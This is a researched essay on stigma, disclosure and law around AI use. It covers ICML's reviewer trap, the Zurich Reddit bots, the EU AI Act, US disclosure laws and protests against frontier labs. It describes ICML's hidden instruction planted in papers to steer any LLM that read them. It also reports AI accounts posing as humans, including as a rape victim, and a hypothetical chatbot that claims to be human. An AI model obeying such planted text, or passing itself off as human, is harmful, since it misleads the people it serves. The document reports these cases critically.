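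In 2026 the organisers of another large computer science conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), put each reviewer under one of two rules about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers had submitted 24,661 papers, and thousands of their peers reviewed them. The strict rule banned LLMs. The looser one let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers did not impose the strict rule on anyone who had asked for the looser one.

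Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how they caught people who broke the strict rule. They hid an instruction in each paper's file for any LLM that processed it to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers had drawn each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They also checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had spotted the instruction and was only mentioning it.

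They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the suspect reviews. Of them, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own papers, and the organisers rejected all 497 of those papers regardless of merit. ICML's *LLM Policy* had already listed this penalty as a possible consequence.

The trap produced evidence that disapproval alone could not have. Other researchers may suspect that a bland review came from a chatbot, but they can't prove it, and they usually don't know who wrote it. The organisers knew every reviewer's name and controlled something each author wanted. They did not need to shame the offenders publicly, and their announcement did not name them.

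Even so, the organisers probably missed most of the reviewers who broke the rule. Kim and colleagues later surveyed reviewers anonymously, excluding those who had been caught. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under the strict rule, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. About 11,300 reviewers worked under that rule. If 22.5% of those who weren't caught broke it, the organisers missed about 2,400 offenders and caught 506, or about one in six. The true share caught may be even lower, because some offenders will have avoided the survey or lied in it.

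The odds of being caught also depended on how a reviewer used the LLM. The instruction hidden in the paper caught reviewers who uploaded the paper and pasted the LLM's answer into their review. A reviewer who drafted her own comments and asked a chatbot only to fix the grammar ran almost no risk, because she never gave the chatbot the paper. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless offenders.

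The strict rule changed behaviour. Some reviewers were willing to work under either rule, and the organisers assigned some of these at random, so the comparison is not skewed by people who dislike AI tending to choose strict rules. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. It classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict rule and 35.4% under the looser one. Pangram makes mistakes, but its input did not include which rule applied, so the difference of about 13 percentage points is good evidence of an effect.

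It is less clear how much of that effect came from fear, because the strict rule combined an explicit ban, a reviewer's agreement to follow it and the threat of losing one's own papers, and the experiment did not vary these separately. Among reviewers who had avoided LLMs and explained why, 61.7% cited the policy. Some may have feared punishment, while others may have wanted to keep a promise. Either way, a clear private rule had an effect that He and Bu could not detect in journals, where authors face vaguer demands and little risk of being found out.

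No one yet knows whether the 497 rejections will deter reviewers in later years. Several survey respondents called the trap "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. Other conferences have adopted similar penalties but detect violations differently. NeurIPS (2026), another leading machine-learning conference, announced that it would reject 178 papers from its track for opinion pieces, 18.4% of the total, after running submissions through Pangram. It asked for evidence that humans had done substantial work on 123 others.

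Programs such as Pangram can find AI text without a trap, but they carry a greater risk of false accusations. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified human writing as LLM-written if an LLM had polished it. At a conference of this size, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after examiners judged that parts of his answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check grammar.

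### Bots on Reddit and books that never existed

Hidden AI in a review mainly concerns other researchers, but hidden AI has misled members of the public too. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling the members, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim or as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Others drew on an AI model's guesses about a member's age, sex and politics, based on that member's earlier posts.

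The researchers wrote in a draft paper that the AI comments had changed people's minds several times as often as human ones, and that members had never voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. Reddit later said that its systems had detected many of the accounts, but the people arguing with them did not know this. The experiment became known because the researchers told the forum's moderators afterwards.

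The reaction was fierce after the moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit would make legal demands. The university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results, giving up the main reward for several months' work. But they had revealed the deception because academics need to publish, and a political campaign or an advertiser running the same accounts might have no reason to reveal it.

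Newspaper readers caught a deception in May 2025. The *Chicago Sun-Times* had printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist, though the paper credited them to real novelists such as Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and had not checked it. He wrote it for King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed it. He admitted his mistake within days, and King Features stopped working with him.

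Readers discovered his use of AI because anyone could search for the books. If the AI had listed 15 real novels, he would probably still have the work. Disgrace in cases like this results from a visible error, so it will become rarer as AI systems make fewer such errors, even if writers hide their use of AI just as often.

Punishment also requires a culprit who can be identified. In August 2025, *Wired*, *Business Insider* and several other publications removed articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard after an editor could not find the town described in a pitch from her. The trade magazine *Press Gazette* investigated and found reasons to doubt that she existed. The name is now useless, but whoever was behind it can choose another. Most of the lasting embarrassment fell on the editors, who now have good reason to phone unfamiliar contributors before publishing them.

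### Disapproval of lying and disapproval of AI

In the Reddit case, people were angry mainly about the deception. In the disclosure experiments, people who truthfully disclosed using AI were trusted less. Stigma against deception encourages people to disclose their AI use, while stigma against the use itself encourages them to hide it. Someone who admits using AI faces only the second stigma, but someone caught hiding it faces both.

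Someone who admits using AI receives a penalty u, while someone caught concealing it receives u plus an extra penalty c. Disclosure has the lower expected penalty only if the chance of detection is above u/(u + c). In the earlier example, u was 18 and c was 12, so the threshold was 18/30, or 60%. If people objected less to AI use and u fell to 6, the threshold would drop to 6/18, or about 33%. If they did not object at all, even a small chance of detection would make disclosure the better choice.

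The designer can also work without AI. Suppose using it saves her 10 worth of work and c stays at 12. The table shows her net gain or loss from each choice, compared with working without AI.

| Penalty for using AI | Detection rate | Use it and admit it | Use it and hide it | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | −8 | +7 | Hide it |
| 18 | 40% | −8 | −2 | Do without AI |
| 6 | 10% | +4 | +8.2 | Hide it |
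| 6 | 40% | +4 | +2.8 | Admit it |

With these invented numbers, stigma leads the designer to hide her use of AI whenever detection is poor. If detection improves, a strong stigma leads her to give up AI. She uses it openly only if detection is better and the stigma is milder. Reducing the stigma alone doesn't make her honest, which is a reason to doubt that workplaces can solve the problem just by telling staff that AI is acceptable.

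Disclosing AI use lowers people's opinion of the work, which makes honesty about AI harder to sustain than the norm against plagiarism. A writer who admits to borrowing an idea, by citing its author, loses nothing and may even look well read.

Some people would reply that the stigma against using AI is justified. Among ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used LLMs, 11.8% considered peer review a job for humans however capable the models become. A reader may want a memoir written by a person, and a teacher needs to see what the student can do. Disapproving of any AI use is reasonable in such cases, but without a way to detect it, people will mostly punish those who honestly disclose it.

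This argument rests more on incentives than on direct evidence. Nobody seems to have changed the size of the penalty in a real workplace and measured how many people then hid their use of AI. The lack of disclosure in He and Bu's journals fits the argument, but it would also fit ignorance of the rules. At ICML, many reviewers blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Under the looser rule, which asked them to separate polishing a review from drafting it, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, compared with 22.5% under the outright ban. The comparison is rough, because reviewers who liked AI tended to choose the looser rule, but it suggests that people who are unsure what is wrong commit breaches that no stigma would have prevented.

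### Is the penalty fading?

Early evidence from fiction and poetry suggests that the penalty for using AI grows as more people use it. If people penalise AI partly because it seems unusual, the penalty should shrink instead. In March 2023, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing AI had no meaningful effect on how people judged creative work. Their larger series of experiments, which ran from that month until June 2024, found the consistent penalty described above. Either readers became more critical as AI became more familiar, or the effect was there all along and the first experiments were too small to detect it.

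Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to stop people from losing trust in those who admit using it. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear, and frequent AI users lost trust too. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, they say it is unclear whether this effect will fade. Two of the suspicions they identified, that the person made little effort and that the work is not really theirs, could persist even if everyone used AI.

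Specialists may be more relaxed about AI use. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers. Humans had written some, an LLM had written others, and an LLM had edited the rest. Some readers knew which was which, while others had to guess. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that the readers who knew gave all three kinds higher ratings and most often preferred the edited version. The others guessed badly, and their guesses affected their ratings. But the task made them think about AI, which an author who simply leaves AI unmentioned does not do. The result suggests that disclosing AI use earns better ratings than arousing suspicion, but leaves open whether it does better than not mentioning AI when readers have no suspicions.

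ICLR went further for its 2027 conference by requiring every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. Authors who used AI can no longer hide it by omission, so they must either disclose it or lie. Leysen and colleagues read these sections in 160 randomly selected submissions and found none whose authors claimed to have used no AI. When everyone discloses AI use, a reviewer who marks papers down for it marks them all down equally, so no author is at a disadvantage.

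The stigma persists there, but it may have moved to heavier uses. Leysen and colleagues took 150 of the papers, changed only the statement about AI, and had six AI systems review the different versions. None rated papers significantly lower when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research than when it said that the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' supervision. In a simulated conference with one such reviewer, this last statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18% of the accepted papers, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

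AI reviewers may not judge as people do, though earlier studies that Leysen and colleagues cite found that human readers also mind AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. Researchers in the ICML survey made a similar distinction. They widely accepted AI for polishing a review but were much less willing to let it assess a paper's originality. Authors at ICLR seem to be aware of this distinction. In 24 of the 160 papers, they reported that AI had done research work largely on its own, but most of them still wrote that it had "assisted" or used similar words. Others mentioned only help with "writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting punctuation to producing the whole text.

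## What does the law add against deceptive AI?

ICLR could make authors disclose their use of AI because the conference decides which papers to accept. Nobody has similar power over an online shop whose chatbot poses as a person, or over a stranger who posts a faked video of a politician, so in such cases the state has to impose a duty to disclose. The European Union's AI Act creates a broad duty, while the United States relies on a patchwork of state laws and on older federal rules against deceiving consumers.

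### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act places some duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, and others on deployers, who use a system professionally. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Each duty also has an exemption for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

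| What the system does | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Other exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Generates or alters images, video, audio or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | Standard editing help, such as spelling correction, and changes that leave the substance alone |
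| Recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None |
| Produces deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Art and satire have a lighter duty. |

The Commission reads "obviously" narrowly. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers counts as obviously AI, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not, even though most people know that chatbots exist. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions or the word "assistant" is not enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. An AI agent that books or negotiates for a customer must also reveal whom it is acting for.

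Disclosing a forbidden practice does not make it lawful. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' moods must tell them, but an employer generally may not read its workers' emotions even if it tells them.

The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that closely resemble a real or plausible person, place or event and would pass as authentic. The duty for text covers subjects such as politics, the courts and public health. To be exempt, a publisher needs a reviewer with relevant expertise who can change or reject the text and who does more than skim it.

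These limits exclude much of the conduct that has made people angry. The Act exempts purely personal use, so the deployer's duties don't apply to students who have AI write their homework or to private individuals who post deepfakes on social media. A newspaper may print an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it. The invented summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* was hardly a matter of public interest under the Act. Even an experiment like the one on Reddit might be exempt, since the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one.

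### Dates, fines and a voluntary code

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That period has ended, so all four duties are now in force. The law firm Reed Smith points out that nobody has to go back and label deepfakes or mark output from before August.

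The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) also presents a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from hundreds of interested parties. The code's two parts cover how providers should mark AI output and how deployers should label deepfakes and public-interest text. The code does not cover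 the requirement that chatbots identify themselves.

Companies that sign the code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company behind Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was not on the list. A firm can obey the Act without signing, so the company's absence does not by itself show a breach. But a public list lets customers and journalists ask why a name is missing.

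No investigation or fine under Article 50 seems to have become public in the article's first four months. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act's new enforcement powers to more than 30 companies, asking about safety, security and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

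Four months is too short to call this a failure, but some countries were badly prepared. National authorities do most of the enforcing, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems inside very large platforms. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

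### Outrage first, then a ban

A "nudifier" is an AI tool that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. Early in 2026, Grok users caused an international outcry by generating thousands of these images, including some of minors. X responded by blocking Grok from undressing real people. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban nudifiers. After the scandal, lawmakers added a ban that became known as the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

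Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has banned anyone from marketing a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for a missing label.

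Disgrace worked on X within weeks because X has advertisers, ordinary users and a well-known owner. It has much less effect on a site that sells only nudification. The site's customers want what the public condemns, and its owners often stay anonymous. In the earlier inequality, these owners have almost no standing to lose. The law therefore adds the most against offenders who care little about public opinion.

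Labels would not help here either, because a fake nude harms the woman in it even if everyone knows that AI made it. Lawmakers readily agreed on this, and Parliament and the Council had both approved the ban by the end of June, about half a year after the scandal. But just before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, and the Belgian parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

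The main American federal law on deceptive AI, the Take It Down Act of 2025, targets the publication of images more than the tools that make them. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### The American patchwork

California's bot-disclosure law has been in force since July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that has a human name but describes a mattress truthfully may therefore be legal. Clear disclosure removes any liability. The law sets no penalty, so the attorney general would have to use California's unfair competition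 law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general is not publicly known to have brought a case under the bot law.

Maine went further in 2025 by banning businesses from using a chatbot that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they disclose that it isn't. The ban applies regardless of what the business intended.

California's companion-chatbot law has applied since January 2026 to systems built to meet people's social needs, such as artificial friends and partners. It exempts customer-service bots. Operators must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on officials taking action.

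California's AI Transparency Act resembles the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. Legislators postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not text, and offer the public a free tool that detects the marks. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

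At the federal level, the FTC enforces a general ban on deception. Its best-known AI cases under that ban mostly concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, rather than companies that hid their use of it. For example, DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. An older case is closer to a bot posing as a person. In 2016, the owners of the dating site Ashley Madison paid about $1.6 million to settle charges that included luring customers with fake profiles of women.

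Since October 2024 an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to customers who do not exist. The rule allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and in December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. That month it also cancelled its order barring Rytr, a writing service, from offering a feature that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. Rytr's critics had not changed their minds, but the commission had new members and concluded that the original complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened AI innovation.

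| Rule | Applies from | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | No investigation or fine known |
| EU nudifier ban | 2 December 2026 | No case known in its first days |
| California bot law | 1 July 2019 | No case by the attorney general known |
| California companion-chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Too new for a record of judgments |
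| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Too new for a record of judgments |
| FTC's general ban on deception | Long before AI | Several AI settlements, mostly over exaggerated claims |
| FTC rule on fake reviews | 21 October 2024 | Warning letters to ten companies |

### A chatbot called Emma

A hypothetical European company with 120 employees and a turnover of €40 million sells kitchens online. Its sales chatbot is called Emma, has a photograph of a smiling woman, and tells shoppers that she has the same worktop at home. Because the company had Emma built and runs it under its own name, it counts as the provider and must disclose that Emma is an AI. If it had bought a finished chatbot, the supplier would have that duty, but the company would still be responsible under consumer law for the false claim about the worktop.

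Shoppers may suspect that Emma is an AI when she answers a long question in two seconds at three in the morning. The employees and contractors who built Emma know, but they could lose their jobs or the contract if they speak up. Anyone else can find out by asking Emma whether she is human. If she says yes, a screenshot is good evidence. Emma is much easier to expose than an influencer's secret fee because the company repeats the breach in front of every customer.

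An offended shopper can leave, post the screenshot or complain to the national authority. The authority can fine the company and order it to change the chatbot. In Germany, competitors can also sue over unfair commercial practices. The maximum fine is 3% of €40 million, or €1.2 million, because a company of this size faces the lower of the two limits.

A company may gain a lot by passing its AI off as human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A telephone sales chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers did not know it was a chatbot, but telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. People were less used to talking to AI then, so the loss today could be smaller.

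Suppose Emma's disguise brings in an extra €100,000 of profit a year. If the company is caught, it loses business worth €200,000. Few existing customers would buy another kitchen soon anyway, but new buyers may read about the scandal. The authority also fines the company €300,000, a quarter of the maximum, which raises the total loss to €500,000. Honesty is then more profitable if the yearly chance of being caught exceeds 20% (100,000/500,000), compared with 50% (100,000/200,000) without the fine.

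In this example, the law adds most by funding inspections, because the fine alone is not enough if nobody checks. If chance complaints expose one such company in twenty each year, the expected loss is 0.05 × €500,000 = €25,000, and the disguise is still profitable. If an authority tested a quarter of all sales chatbots every year, the expected loss would rise to €125,000. Testing that many is realistic, because each test takes a few minutes and European consumer authorities have already carried out a similar sweep of influencers.

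A company selling to Californians would face a less certain penalty. Emma's false story about the worktop could bring the company under the state's bot law, and 400 such conversations could in theory lead to $1 million in penalties. But the attorney general would have to prove intent, whereas Article 50 requires the notice regardless of intent.

### Getting round the rules

Labels are easy to remove. People can crop a visible one out of a picture. Some providers attach a signed record of origin to the file, but a screenshot doesn't copy that record. Others add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a program can detect. It usually survives a screenshot, but heavy editing can destroy it. Text is even harder to mark, because rewording disturbs any pattern in the word choice. According to Gao Ya's Yicai report, OpenAI used both signed records and watermarks by August 2026 but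 planned to extend them to text later, although Article 50 already covers text.

Marks can still be useful if most people don't bother to remove them, just as ICML's easily avoided trap still caught careless reviewers. Removing a mark also takes a deliberate act, so it is harder to plead ignorance afterwards. But the AI Act doesn't require platforms to keep the marks on what their users upload, and the Commission only encourages them to do so. California's law, by contrast, is due to forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping such records starting in January 2027.

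Partial labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more believable, as it seems to have done for influencers' hidden advertisements in Germany.

Article 50 also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the marking and may lose customers' trust by disclosing that they use AI, while dishonest companies avoid both. A duty that applies to everyone can remove that disadvantage, as ICLR's did, but only if the authorities catch enough of those who fail to disclose.

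The exemptions soften this, since someone who uses AI to correct spelling doesn't have to label the text, and neither does a newspaper whose editors properly check an AI draft. This seems a sensible compromise, because labels warn readers about text that nobody has checked, while careful publishers avoid the disclosure penalty. But readers cannot see whether an editor reviewed the text, so a publisher can falsely claim the exemption at little risk.

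The law is hardest to enforce against foreign and anonymous offenders. The AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the output inside it, but an authority in Vienna cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no European assets or from someone it cannot identify. A private person who posts a political deepfake may not even have to label it.

Anonymity protects offenders less than it seems to, though, because they need other people's help. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. A magician then told reporters that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million under a law against faking caller numbers, and the company that carried the calls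 paid $1 million. A jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges. The company's penalty may matter more for the future, since carriers want to stay in business and can check who is calling.

San Francisco's city attorney used a similar approach against nudifiers. In 2024 he sued the operators of 16 websites, several of whom he could not name. Within about a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had paid $100,000. The suit did more against these sites than years of public disgust had, although some may have reopened under other names and blocked visitors can go elsewhere.

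## Can stigma restrain the companies building the most advanced AI?

Frontier labs have far more to lose from disgrace than the anonymous owners of a nudifier site. They operate under their own names, compete for a small pool of researchers, and depend on customers and investors who could go elsewhere. Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone have therefore asked whether the public could shame the industry into slowing down.

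### The case for making AI research shameful

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash against AI was likely and could slow its development more than regulation would. He expected the backlash to start with fairly ordinary harms, such as lawyers and accountants losing their jobs, companies selling sexual chatbots modelled on real people, and criminals hijacking drones or self-driving cars. He thought public anger would then spread to research on the most capable systems and cut off the resources that research needs.

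Miller thought researchers were especially vulnerable to stigma, because they are used to prestige and few have learned to live with contempt. They could also earn a good living in computer games or cybersecurity, so many would leave if friends and family began to treat their work as evil. He expected funds that already avoid tobacco and weapons to avoid AI too, and chipmakers, cloud companies, banks and law firms to drop AI customers to protect their reputations. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against a despised industry, and citizens would report people who broke them. Miller thought a few million influential and committed people would be enough, since they would already outnumber the industry.

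Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made a related argument in December 2022 that did not rely on shame. She objected to the common assumption that nobody could slow AI down, so thinking about it was pointless. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back for decades, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Another was a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

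Grace also questioned whether building dangerous AI is in anyone's interest. A company gains nothing by being first to build a system that kills everyone, its founders included. If she is right, convincing a founder of the danger could restrain him when shaming him would not. But it may not if he expects a more careless rival to build the system anyway.

Most objections to Miller start from the profits at stake. Critics replied that few despised trades have offered profits as large as those of general-purpose AI, where even a small improvement makes a product more useful to millions of people. Miller answered that behaviour genetics and research on intelligence had also promised large benefits until public hostility suppressed them. The comparison is weak because those fields relied mostly on grants and had little to sell.

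Disapproval would also have to be nearly universal. Suppose that 50,000 people can do frontier research and the leading labs need 5,000 of them. Even if stigma persuaded 90% never to work on AI, the labs could fill every post by paying enough. The people who stayed would probably care less about the danger, since those who cared most would have left first. Work could also move to a country where AI isn't stigmatized, or to a military laboratory that doesn't depend on a good reputation. And because the harms that anger people most tend to come from everyday products, a backlash might produce rules for chatbots but not for training more powerful models.

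### Researchers who resign in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, where he was a researcher, was a public test of Miller's argument about staff. Announcing it on 8 September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he believed that Anthropic was trying its best.

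Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. Giving them up makes him more credible than a critic who leaves rich, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would cut corners later under pressure to race. His resignation could attach stigma to the race as a whole, but he did not report a particular act that anyone could punish.

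The visible effect on Anthropic was small. No mass departure seems to have followed, and within seven weeks the company had filed to go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An earlier resignation had not slowed the company either. *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026) describes how the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left in February because he could not reconcile the work with his values, while Anthropic was running a major advertising campaign.

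People who leave one lab in protest often join another. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Moves like his punish the lab that behaves worse, which is useful, but they don't shrink the industry the way Miller expected.

Publicity did change how OpenAI treats people who leave. In the same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, and the company told former employees that it would not take their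 shares and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI could hardly deny the practice, because it was in writing. Current employees also had reason to be angry, since the threat applied to their own shares. OpenAI also lost little by dropping the threat. The change matters mainly because it makes other misconduct easier to detect. Suppose 20 employees know that a lab skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 3% chance of telling outsiders. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If fear of losing their shares cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 18%.

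Other companies may not have learned the same lesson. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Rivals shame xAI

Researchers at other labs know what a careful release involves, so they can spot omissions that the public would miss. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI did not publish a model card, the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and limits. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless", while acknowledging that Anthropic and other labs had faults too.

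The two researchers risked little by criticising xAI, and their criticism may have helped their employers, so xAI's supporters had a reason to discount it. Yet on 20 August xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a revised risk management framework. The card reported tests of whether Grok would help with biological, chemical and computer attacks, and of how often it lied. Later Grok models came with cards too.

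Shame may not fully explain the new documents. xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice two days before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The documents also did not signal a general improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a D that July, and a year later the grade had fallen to an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a worrying test result to the decision to release a model.

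### The boycott of OpenAI

Customers punished OpenAI in early 2026 for a contract with the US Defense Department. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its contract with the department after refusing to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its deal hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the department had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's, but the timing still looked bad. Users organised a boycott called QuitGPT, and Claude replaced ChatGPT as the top app in Apple's App Store that weekend.

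| Measure | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% in a day | eWeek |
| US downloads of ChatGPT, the same weekend | Down 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday | eWeek |
| ChatGPT uninstalls compared with a year earlier | Up 413% in March and 132% in April | Shopifreaks |
| ChatGPT's share of the US chatbot app market | 45.3% in January, 38.1% in April | Apptopia |
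| Claude's share of the same market | 1.5% in January, 13.1% in April | Apptopia |

The uninstall figures come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* and Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). They sound more dramatic than they are. A 295% rise is almost four times the usual number, so if one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday.

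The market shares in Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) are better evidence of a lasting change, but the boycott cannot explain all of it. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that ChatGPT was already losing ground to rivals. Claude also gained 11.6 percentage points while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so at least 4.4 points of Claude's gain came from other apps. Claude's share of chatbot referrals to other websites, a different measure, fell from 2.91% in March to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar (2026).

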